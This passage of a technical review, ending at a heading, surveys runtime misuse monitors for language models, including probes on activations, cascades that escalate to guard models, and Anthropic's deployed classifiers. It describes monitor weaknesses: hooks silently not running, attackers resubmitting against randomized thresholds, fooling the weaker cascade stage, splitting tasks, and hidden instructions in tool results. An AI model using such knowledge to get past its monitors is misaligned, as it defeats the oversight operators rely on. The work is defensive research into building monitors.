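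### Monitors that silently stop working

Researchers usually read activations with a *hook*, a piece of Python code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. During a replay, the hook doesn't run. In one test in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, the instruments added no overhead because their counters never moved during the workload. A misuse monitor with this fault would appear to add no overhead and would never raise an alarm. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* guards against this by sending the user a fixed refusal whenever the capture step has not run.

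Switching CUDA graphs off makes hooks work again but slows the model. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) compared their own serving system with two popular research tools by changing the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens. It rose by 1.2% with OrigaMI, which puts the same operation inside the CUDA graph.

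Monitors that use attention weights have a further difficulty, because fast attention software computes these weights in small blocks and never writes them to the GPU's main memory. Recomputing them for a monitor lowered throughput by 19.9% in a test with 16,000-token prompts. Blum and colleagues modified the attention software to save only the weights above a threshold, which reduced the drop in throughput to 5.2%.

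A monitor inside the graph is also harder to add once the engine is running. The operator normally has to restart the engine, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and lost the KV cache of every request in progress. OrigaMI can switch a preloaded monitor on or off in microseconds, and a switched-off monitor adds no measurable overhead.

### Copying activations off the GPU

Capturing an activation takes very little time if the activation stays on the GPU. Gao captured one layer on Qwen2.5-7B and found no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. These figures exclude the time needed to run the probe, and eight requests is a light load for a public service.

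Sending activations to the CPU can take much longer. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested a vLLM add-on called vLLM Hook that made the model wait for every copy. Even at one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without it. (*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a version that captures activations inside the CUDA graph by default, so this result may not apply to it.)

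Yu and colleagues' own system, DMI-Lib, copies the activations into a separate GPU buffer, then moves them to the CPU in the background. Exporting every layer's output this way increased the time per token by less than 10% at up to 16 requests per second. However, the connection between GPU and CPU limits how much data can be exported. In a test that only processed prompts, which produces activations fastest, recording at a small set of points increased the running time by 13% to 32%. Recording at all 325 points, including attention weights, increased it by 575% to 726%. When the connection is full, the operator has to slow the service down or stop recording some requests.

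Large exports are more practical when no user is waiting. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations to train an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens overnight. Ten eight-GPU machines, each processing 14,000 tokens per second, needed about six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

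Each layer of the model was split across the eight GPUs, so no single GPU held a complete activation during part of the layer's computation. Goodfire captured activations just after the GPUs had combined their results. Its software copied them to a GPU buffer, moved them to the CPU in the background, then sorted the mixed batches back into separate documents. The texts already existed, so the model only had to process them as prompts. Goodfire could therefore leave out CUDA graphs, which mainly help with generation. The result shows that training data for an SAE can be collected at this scale, but it doesn't measure the overhead of monitoring replies as the model writes them.

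### How GateWatch runs inside vLLM

GateWatch, Spanioli and David's system of short logical rules over SAE features, keeps both the capture and the verdict on the GPU and inside the CUDA graph. It works in four steps:

1. Before the service starts, the server lists every feature that any rule uses and removes duplicates, so that it computes each one only once.
2. As each layer finishes, the server computes the listed features for that layer, compares each with its threshold and stores the answers as single bits. It doesn't keep the activation.
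3. The server updates a small record for each request. One bit per feature shows whether the feature has been active on any token so far, and a two-bit counter shows whether it has been active at least twice. vLLM already gives every request a numbered slot, so this record survives changes of batch and prompts split over several passes.
4. After the last layer, the server looks up all the verdicts in tables.

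A rule with five two-input gates has at most six inputs, which can occur in $2^6 = 64$ combinations. The server therefore works out the verdict for every combination in advance and stores all of them in one 64-bit integer $T$. During service, the input bits $b_1, \dots, b_m$ give the position of the right verdict:

$$j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} 2^{i-1} b_i, \qquad \text{verdict} = \text{bit } j \text{ of } T$$

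For example, a rule might flag a request if feature 1 or feature 2 is active. Its verdicts for neither feature, only feature 1, only feature 2 and both are 0, 1, 1 and 1, stored at positions 0 to 3. Written from the highest position down, they form the binary number 1110, so $T = 14$. If only feature 1 is active, $j = 1$, and the bit at position 1 is 1, so the server flags the request. A complicated rule takes no longer to evaluate than a simple one, so the GPU can easily evaluate a thousand rules together.

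Spanioli and David compared the verdicts inside vLLM with those from a separate reference program. The two sets differed in 14 of 7,014 cases, which is consistent with rounding near the features' thresholds.

### A thousand monitors on one GPU

To measure the overhead, Spanioli and David ran 1,000 monitors of each type alongside Gemma-2-9B on one A100 with 80 GB of memory. Only 48 of the GateWatch rules were real. The rest copied the logic and layers of real rules but used randomly chosen features. Most of the comparison probes that covered all layers had random weights. The results therefore concern only speed and memory.

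The table compares each setup with the same server running no monitors. The last column gives the increase in 99th-percentile time per generated token at 8 requests per second.

| 1,000 monitors | Layers and tokens used | KV cache kept | Throughput kept | Rise in slow-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | One layer, last token | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.6% |
| Neural-network probes | One layer, last token | 99.7% | 96.8% | 2.3% |
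| SAE probes, full encoder | One layer, last token | 98.7% | 95.8% | 4.4% |
| GateWatch | One layer, last token | 99.9% | 97.6% | 1.0% |
| Linear probes | All layers, all tokens | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Neural-network probes | All layers, all tokens | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| SAE probes, needed features only | All layers, all tokens | 72.2% | 66.1% | 95.5% |
| GateWatch | All layers, all tokens | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

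With one layer monitored, the type of monitor makes little difference, though linear probes are slightly faster than GateWatch. With all 42 layers monitored at every token, GateWatch and linear probes keep nearly all of the throughput, while the other two monitors lose between a fifth and a third.

Linear probes need little memory because the average of a linear probe's scores equals its score on the average activation. The server therefore stores only one running number per probe, or 3.9 KiB per request for all 1,000. The neural-network probes in this test need the average activation, because a network's output on an average generally differs from its average output. Storing that average for all 42 layers takes 588 KiB per request. GateWatch's bits and counters take 0.98 KiB.

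These records account for only a small part of the lost KV cache. At 588 KiB per request, 256 requests use 147 MiB, a small share of an 80 GB card. Most of the loss probably comes from the networks' 4.5 GiB of weights and from temporary working memory.

The 95.5% rise in delay for SAE probes was measured at 8 requests per second, which was close to the most the server could handle with the probes running. Without monitors, it could handle 11.2 requests per second, and the SAE probes reduced this to 73.6% of that, or about 8.2. The rise would probably be much smaller on a less busy server.

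Processing each layer as it finishes, instead of storing all the layers until the end, raised the throughput kept with linear probes from 85.1% to 95.8% when the probes averaged over all tokens. For probes that used only the last token, it raised the figure from 92.3% to 95.2%, but the increase in slow-case delay grew from 4.5% to 10.3%. This may be because the GPU runs a small extra job at every layer, and the fixed time this takes matters more during generation, when each pass handles few tokens. An operator who cares most about delay might prefer to store the layers until the end, despite the lower throughput.

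### Updating an attention probe token by token

A running total also works for attention probes. The cost calculations gave the update rule, and Kramár and colleagues derive it as follows. If token $j$ has harm score $s_j$ and relevance score $r_j$, the probe's output after $n$ tokens is

$$A_n = \frac{1}{Z_n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j} s_j, \qquad Z_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j}$$

The sum of weighted scores equals $Z_n A_n$, so the server can recover it without the individual scores. A new token adds one term to this sum and one to the total weight:

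$$A_{n+1} = \frac{Z_n A_n + e^{r_{n+1}} s_{n+1}}{Z_{n+1}}$$

Replacing $Z_n$ with $Z_{n+1} - e^{r_{n+1}}$ gives the earlier rule, in which the output moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the new score. Here $\beta = e^{r_{n+1}}/Z_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight.

Suppose three ordinary tokens each have a score of −1 and a weight of 1, so $Z = 3$ and $A = -1$. A suspicious token then arrives with a score of +4 and a weight of 5. The total weight becomes 8, $\beta$ is 0.625, and the output rises to $-1 + 0.625 \times (4 - (-1)) = 2.125$. Calculating the output from all four tokens gives the same result, $(-3 + 20)/8 = 2.125$.

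The exponentials can become too large for the computer to store. A 32-bit number overflows when $r$ exceeds about 88. The server can avoid this by storing the logarithm $\ell_n = \ln Z_n$ and updating it with

$$\ell_{n+1} = m + \ln\left(e^{\ell_n - m} + e^{r_{n+1} - m}\right), \qquad m = \max(\ell_n, r_{n+1})$$

Neither exponent can now be above zero, and $\beta$ becomes $e^{r_{n+1} - \ell_{n+1}}$. For example, if $\ell_n$ and $r_{n+1}$ are both 100, $\ell_{n+1}$ is 100.69 and $\beta$ is 0.5.

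A probe with ten attention heads stores 20 numbers per request, two for each head. The rolling-means probe also stores the values for the last ten tokens and the highest result so far. Running totals are enough only if the probe has a single attention step and weighs every token by the same learned rule. With several attention steps, a new token can change the results for earlier tokens.

### Selective probes compared with running a guard model first

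Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, measured the delay that users would notice if a probe replaced a guard model. Their probes use every prompt token at every layer, first combining the tokens within each layer into one vector and then combining the layers' vectors. The simplest version takes a plain average or maximum, the second learns a weight for each token and layer, and the third uses self-attention, which also passes information between tokens.

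The test used 2,000 prompts of up to 512 tokens, one at a time, and Llama-3.2-3B generated a single token for each. The guard models finished their check before Llama-3.2-3B started.

| Setup | Time per request | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With simple pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With learned-weight probe | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With self-attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
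| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion weights) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The self-attention probe scored almost as well as WildGuard on the WildGuardMix test, with an F1 of 88.6 against 88.9, and added 14 milliseconds of delay compared with WildGuard's 74. The simple pooling probe scored 82.8 and added 3.2 milliseconds. It has only about 3,000 learned weights, so most of that delay must have come from collecting and pooling activations from every layer.

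These delays look large as percentages because the test generated only one token per request. The self-attention probe adds 52% to such a short request, but if the model wrote 200 tokens at an assumed 10 milliseconds each, the probe would add 0.7% and WildGuard 3.6%. An operator could also run the guard model on another GPU while the main model processes the prompt, which would hide some of the guard model's delay without reducing the computation it needs. Because the test handled one request at a time, it doesn't measure how much any of these checks would reduce a busy server's throughput.

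### Which resource runs out first

A busy server running large checks will probably run out of memory before it runs out of computing capacity. Blum and colleagues ran five SAEs with Llama-3.1-70B on four A100s, and the SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. When the team stopped running the SAEs but left them in memory, the server completed requests 12% faster. Returning the memory to the KV cache added a further 20%, because the server could then handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35. But the test used 6,000-token prompts and replies to put pressure on the KV cache. If conversations are short and the cache is never full, losing that memory doesn't slow the server, and the extra time per token matters more. Across four models, an SAE on one layer raised the time per token by 2.6% to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8%.

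Monitoring more tokens adds little overhead if the monitor can reduce each token to a few running statistics. The overhead becomes large when the monitor has to store whole vectors or move activations off the GPU. Moving activations can saturate the connection to the CPU well before the GPU runs short of memory or computing power.

As the number of monitors grows, throughput depends more on how they share work than on how many there are. The nine lighter applications that Blum and colleagues tested lowered throughput by an average of 1.84% when each ran alone. Some of these applications changed activations as well as reading them. Six running together reduced throughput from 7,435 to 6,815 tokens per second, or about 8%. A thousand GateWatch rules reduced throughput by less than half as much because the server computes their features together and evaluates all the rules in one step.

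These results come mostly from models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and the thousand-monitor test covers one 9-billion-weight model on one GPU. Linear probes should account for a smaller share of the computation in larger models, because their arithmetic grows in proportion to the model's width while the model's grows roughly with the square of the width. An SAE's share doesn't shrink this way if its number of features grows along with the width, because its encoder's arithmetic then also grows with the square.

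## Experiments on two-stage monitoring: a cheap check first, an expensive one when needed

A probe that makes too many mistakes for its scores alone to justify action on users can still serve as the first stage of a *cascade*. The probe scores every request, and the server runs a more compute-intensive model on only some of them.

### Two thresholds and a cost formula

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. If $p(x)$ is the probe's score for request $x$, the verdict is

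$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } p(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the second model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } p(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

In their 2025 study of retrained layers, Cunningham and colleagues left out the upper threshold, so the first check could clear a request but never flag one by itself. The second check can also be a probe, as in *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), which runs a linear probe on every case and a heavier one only on some.

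Suppose the probe costs $c_1$ per request, the second model costs $c_2$, and the escalation rate is $e$. A share $1 - e$ of requests costs $c_1$ and the rest cost $c_1 + c_2$, so the average is

$$C = (1-e)\,c_1 + e\,(c_1 + c_2) = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

When $c_1$ is tiny, the cost relative to running the second model on everything is about $e$. Harmful requests are so rare in real traffic that $e$ depends almost entirely on how many harmless requests the probe escalates. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for misbehaving agents, raising the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 20% increased the escalation rate only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Its first check uses fixed text patterns, costs nothing to run and settled 74.2% of the agents' steps.

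The lower threshold also limits detection, because the second model never receives requests that the probe scores at $\tau_1$ or below. If a share $m$ of harmful requests score that low, the cascade catches at most a share $1 - m$ of all harmful requests.

### A million requests

Take the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The probe costs $1 for all of them, and the second model costs $0.001 per call. The second model catches 80% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. There is no upper threshold. (All these figures are invented.)

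| Harmless requests escalated | Harmful requests escalated | Computing cost | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no probe) | 100 | $1,000 | 20 | 9,999 |
| 10% | 95 | $101 | 24 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 85 | $21 | 32 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 60 | $6 | 52 | 50 |

At an escalation rate of 2%, the probe fails to escalate 15 of the 32 missed requests, and the second model wrongly clears the other 17. Even a perfect second model would miss those 15, because the probe never passes them on.

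Raising the threshold to lower the rate from 10% to 2% saves $80 and misses eight more harmful requests, or $10 saved per missed request. That is too little to justify the misses if each could do serious harm. But people also have to review the alarms, which at $2 each costs about $20,000 without the probe, $2,150 at the 10% setting and $540 at 2%. Most of the cascade's savings therefore come from having fewer false alarms to review.

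This part of the example is optimistic because it assumes that the second model is as accurate on escalated requests as on ordinary ones. The harmless requests that a probe wrongly flags may also be the ones that a language model misclassifies. At worst, all 9,999 of the second model's false alarms would be among the 19,998 harmless requests escalated at 2%, and the probe would save no review work.

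### Savings in the published experiments

McKenzie and colleagues ran their high-stakes probe on every conversation, sent a fixed share with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B examined only 40% of the conversations and the probe alone scored the rest, the combination did as well as the same model examining all of them. By the cost formula, this takes 2.5 times less compute. Across their experiments, they report equal performance with two to three times less compute.

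Some cascades also had a higher AUC than either of their parts, though none beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to the probe improved the results, even though that model alone was worse than the probe. Adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the results much worse than the probe's alone.

The median rule suits these tests because half the conversations are high-stakes. In the million-request example, the median request and nearly all those around it are harmless, so the second model would mostly check ordinary requests. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the rule in a deployed system.

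Kramár and colleagues report a much larger saving on cyberattack prompts. When their selected probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than Flash's own 2.04%, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. This result depended on which cases the probe passed on. The probe alone had an error of 2.64%, so passing on a random 8% would be expected to give about $0.92 \times 2.64 + 0.08 \times 2.04 = 2.59\%$, which is worse than Flash.

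The published figures for this cascade aren't quite consistent. Escalating 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, but an appendix puts the escalation rate for the same cascade at about 3%, which would cost about one thirty-third as much. The escalated prompts may have been shorter than average, since some test prompts had close to a million tokens, but the team doesn't explain the difference.

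The cascades' 95% confidence intervals are also wide, and most of them overlap. The team chose the best operating points by comparing many thresholds on the test results, which may slightly overstate the cascade's performance. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the cascade comes close to Flash for a small fraction of the cost, but much less safe to conclude that it beats Flash. Paying for a stronger second model did not help, as Flash gave better results than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

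### Symmetric bands and separate thresholds

The simplest way to set the thresholds is to take the score $t$ at which the probe alone would flag a request and escalate every request whose score is within $\delta$ of $t$. Increasing $\delta$ uses more compute and, up to a point, improves accuracy. But the band extends equally far on both sides of $t$, even though the two sides are rarely alike.

Suppose that narrowing the band slightly on the lower side saves 300 calls and adds three errors, while narrowing it on the upper side saves 20 calls and adds five. The first change saves 100 calls per added error, and the second saves four. An operator who sets each threshold separately can make the first change without the second, but one who keeps the band symmetric must make both or neither.

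Kramár and colleagues find the best pair of thresholds in the same way. They start by escalating every case in a validation set, then hand cases back to the probe from the bottom or top of the score range, always choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. If the budget falls between what two good pairs require, the server could switch between them at random. The team warns that attackers could exploit this by resubmitting a request until it gets through, so a fixed pair is safer.

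When misuse is rare, little money is saved by adding an upper threshold above which the probe flags requests without sending them to the second model. In the million-request example at 2%, if those requests are the 60 harmful and roughly 5,000 harmless ones in the table's last row, the cascade catches 80 harmful requests instead of 68 and saves another $5, but false alarms rise from 200 to about 5,150. An operator might accept that if a flag only adds a note to a log, but would be unlikely to accept it if a flag blocks the user.

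### Which requests are worth escalating

A probe's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to whether a second opinion will help. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule. Let $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second models are right about case $x$, and let $c$ be the price of a call, measured in errors. Keeping the first verdict has an expected cost of $1 - q_1(x)$, and escalating has one of $1 - q_2(x) + c$. The server should therefore escalate when

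$$q_2(x) - q_1(x) > c$$

For example, let $c = 0.1$. If the probe has a 60% chance of being right about one request and the second model has a 65% chance, the gain of 0.05 is too small to justify calling the second model. If the chances for another request are 80% and 99%, the gain of 0.19 is large enough. A rule based on uncertainty would escalate the first request before the second, because the probe is less certain about it.

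Calling the second model when the probe is uncertain works well if the second model is about equally accurate on every case, because the gain then depends only on the probe. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, this rule can fail when the second model is a specialist that does badly outside its area, when the labels are so noisy that neither model can do better than chance, or when live traffic differs from the training data, which makes the probe's confidence misleading.

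The server can't calculate the gain exactly because it doesn't have the correct label. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained an additional probe to estimate the gain from the activations. They trained it on labelled examples, where the gain is the probability the second model assigned to the correct label minus the probability the safety probe assigned to it.

Two of their cases show how escalating conversations by the probe's uncertainty can go wrong. In one, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the assistant gave instructions. The safety probe rated this low-stakes with high confidence, so the uncertainty rule ranked the conversation 100th of 128 for escalation and the probe's mistake went uncorrected. In the other, the probe correctly rated a routine wrist scan as low-stakes, but the uncertainty rule escalated it and the second model got it wrong.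 The new probe correctly escalated the first conversation and did not escalate the second.

With Gemma-3-27B as the second model and up to 35% of cases escalated, the new rule raised AUC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over McKenzie and colleagues' method. With Llama-3.2-1B, which was worse than the safety probe, it raised AUC by 4.4 points and accuracy by 6.6. The new rule also stopped escalating at about 35% of cases even when the limit was 80%, because more calls to this weak model would not have helped. Its predictions of the gain from escalating were rough, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true gain for the stronger model.

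Pona and colleagues can also set the threshold so that accuracy stays above a chosen level with 90% confidence. When they required 80% accuracy, their method fell short in 5.6% of 500 trials, compared with 43.6% for picking a threshold that looked good enough on the same data. The more cautious method escalated 45.2% of cases instead of 20.8%, and in about a third of trials it found no threshold it could guarantee.

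These tests also used balanced data. In the million-request example, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, so a guarantee on accuracy would be useless. The operator would need a guarantee on the share of harmful requests missed, which requires many labelled harmful requests.

### Why two checks can beat the better one

A cascade without an upper threshold flags a request only if both the probe and the second model flag it. This removes false alarms that only one of them would raise, which lets the operator make the second model more sensitive. Suppose a lower threshold lets the second model catch 90% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but raises its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the original second model would catch 80 harmful requests and raise 9,999 false alarms if it checked everything. The more sensitive version, checking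 only the 10% of traffic that the probe escalates, would catch about 86 and raise 5,000.

Cunningham and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in 2025, when some cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier used alone. They think the two models made different errors, so the first stage removed far more false alarms than real detections. Anthropic's production cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combines a probe and a separate classifier in its second stage for the same reason. The best cascades in the 2025 study reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained last layer was usually the better first stage, but it adds 4.25% to the compute for every request before any escalation. When the whole system had to use less than 5% of the largest model's compute, a probe with a running average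 did better.

The advantage shrinks when both checks make the same mistakes, because no choice of thresholds can catch a harmful request that both score as harmless. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), which tested guard models and probes at a 1% false positive rate, describes a related problem in its title. If monitors mostly catch requests that the model would have refused anyway, a second monitor may add less protection than its detection rate suggests.

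A confident but wrong probe is a more direct danger, because an attacker only has to fool the weaker of the two checks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly worse first stage could help attackers considerably if it is easier to fool. Their better results on fixed test data may therefore not hold against attackers.

The probe may also be scoring the wrong thing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 text-based monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a tool result such as an email contained an attacker's hidden instructions. Monitors that scored the agent's actions detected these attacks with an AUC of 0.99, while monitors that scored the content of the conversation reached 0.52, which is close to guessing. If a first stage that weak escalated 10% of the traffic, it would probably escalate little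 more than 10% of the attacks. In other transcripts, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and a first stage that scores each message separately could clear them all.

### Screening compared with random sampling

An operator could skip the probe and spend the same budget running the second model on randomly chosen requests. At the 2% setting, the budget covers about 20,000 calls. Those requests would include two of the 100 harmful ones on average, and the second model would catch 1.6 of them, compared with 68 in the cascade. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the same baseline for analysts who can examine a fixed number of files each month. Random selection finds a share of the errors equal to the share of files examined. Screening doesn't need to be very good to beat random selection. *Signed Evidence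 Flow* (2026) proves that screening leaves fewer losses among the unreviewed cases whenever the cases it selects are worse on average than the rest.

Random sampling is better for estimating how much traffic is harmful. In tests of language models for code, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that methods that looked for likely failures found them sooner, but statistical sampling gave the most reliable estimates of accuracy. In web security, *You Get What You Sample* (2026) found that studies limited to the top-ranked sites gave biased estimates for the rest of the web, while random samples remained accurate. The requests that a probe escalates are also a top-ranked sample, so the operator can't work out from them how many harmful requests the probe has cleared.

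Measuring how many harmful requests the probe misses takes a lot of work. At the 2% setting, the probe clears 15 harmful requests among about 980,000, or one in 65,000. If reviewers checked 100,000 cleared requests at random and found no harmful ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 were harmful. That still allows for 29 missed requests per million. The operator can get a more precise estimate by sampling higher-scoring cleared requests more often and weighting the results to correct for it, so that a request with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten.

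A small random sample also gives some protection against people who have learned to fool the probe. Sending 1% of cleared requests to the second model would cost about $10 per million requests and add roughly 100 false alarms. If an attacker gets 200 harmful requests past the probe, the second model has an 87% chance of examining at least one of them, whereas with screening alone it would examine none.

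## Reports from deployed systems

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a monitor that runs on live traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules, called the constitution.

### From two guard models to a probe

The first version, from 2025, had separate guard models for prompts and replies, which together added about 23% to the compute needed to serve the model and refused 0.38% of live requests. Cunningham and colleagues write that the added compute and the refusals limited how widely Anthropic could deploy the system. They rebuilt the design as a baseline, set its compute at a reference value of 100, and changed the design three times.

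The team first switched to an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to make each look harmless alone. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The team reused the old prompt classifier for this without any special training. That classifier is built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model than the one that had checked replies before, so the cost rose to 150.

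The next version was a cascade in which a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times as large, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. This lowered compute use to 27.8. The final version replaced the small model with a linear probe on the monitored model's own activations, which lowered compute use to 3.5.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Live requests refused |
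|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The published numbers are detailed enough to work out where the savings came from. Let $c$ be the compute needed to run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic. The two-stage cascade uses $c/3$ for screening and $0.1c$ for escalated exchanges. Setting the sum equal to the published 27.8 gives $c \approx 64$. The final system escalates 5.5% of traffic and its probe uses almost no compute, so it should need $0.055 \times 64 \approx 3.5$, which matches the published figure.

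On this accounting, about 86 of the 122 points saved between the exchange classifier and the cascade came from a newer classifier and better serving software, and 36 came from screening. (Cunningham and colleagues credit the newer classifier with a threefold saving, which would put $c$ at 50, so some of the figures must be rounded or leave something out.) The final step saved another 24 points. About 21 of them came from removing the screening model, a language model a third the size of the main classifier. It used 77% of the cascade's compute, which was too much for a check that runs on every exchange. About 3 points came from escalating fewer exchanges.

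### Three and a half per cent of what?

The 3.5% figure is the final system's compute as a share of the old monitoring system's compute, not the model's. If the rebuilt original also added 23% to the model's compute, the final system would add $0.035 \times 23\% = 0.8\%$. On the same assumption, the exchange classifier would have added 34.5% and the two-stage cascade 6.4%.

Cunningham and colleagues give no overhead relative to the model for the new system, and the 0.8% figure could be well off because the four systems did not all guard the same model. The rebuilt original guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a larger guarded model needed twice as much compute per token, the same classifier's percentage overhead would halve, even though the classifier would use as much compute as before.

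The refusal rates also have two baselines. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% compares the final system with the 2025 original. The rebuilt original refused only 0.073% of live requests, so most of that improvement came before any of the three redesigns. The final system refused about 40% more requests than the two-stage cascade, but this increase may not be real because the rates come from different models and periods. It is therefore unclear whether the probe reduced refusals, although it clearly reduced compute.

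### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

The final system's probe uses every layer. For each token $t$, the server joins the activations from all layers into one long vector $\psi_t$, and the probe computes a score $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$. During training, an average over that token and the 15 before it replaces each score:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16$$

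As in the earlier moving-window example, one stray word then has little effect.

A harder problem is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every point in it. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would pull the probe's estimate for that paragraph up in one case and down in the other, until it settled near 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the positions:

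$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability, $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $T$ is the exchange's length. The constant $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

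If an exchange has two scored positions, −3 in the opening and +2 later, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the later position gets 99.3%. If the exchange is harmful, the total penalty is 0.15, compared with 1.59 if both positions counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty is 2.11 instead of 1.09, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. This higher penalty for false alarms suits live use, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

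(McKenzie and colleagues also use a softmax, but theirs combines token scores into one verdict. This one only decides how much each position counts during training.)

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did training on the highest probability reached so far in the exchange. This last method is closer to live use, but each training step then depends only on the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. Using fewer layers also let more attacks through.

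### The second verdict

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the server sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a combined score above 0 (an invented threshold). If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the system refuses, even though the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the combined score is −0.25 and the exchange continues. The classifier can therefore overrule the probe only when its score is far enough from 0.

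The exact weights don't seem to matter much, since equal weighting was close to the best in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. They chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers on the same attacks they used to report the results, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is.

In those tests, a cascade of this kind stopped more attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute. The saving was smaller in live service, since escalating 5.5% of traffic takes about one-eighteenth of the compute of running the classifier on everything. A more cautious threshold could explain the difference, because it would send more exchanges to the classifier to reduce misses.

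### A month of live traffic

The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a shadow deployment. For every million requests, the probe would have escalated about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500 of those, or roughly one in 110.

The refusal rate gives only an upper limit on how many users the system interrupts by mistake, so we don't know how many of those 500 refusals were correct. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. The monitor could have caught 90 of the harmful requests and raised 410 false alarms, or caught 10 and raised 490.

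A shadow deployment also does not show how people react to refusals, because the system's verdicts have no effect. Once the system can refuse requests, users may rephrase them, give up or move to another service, and an attacker may use the refusals to work out where the threshold lies.

The live figures show that a classifier's refusal rate on public data can differ greatly from its rate on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On Anthropic's own traffic, it refused 0.038%, less than half the rate on the public data.

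### What paid attackers found

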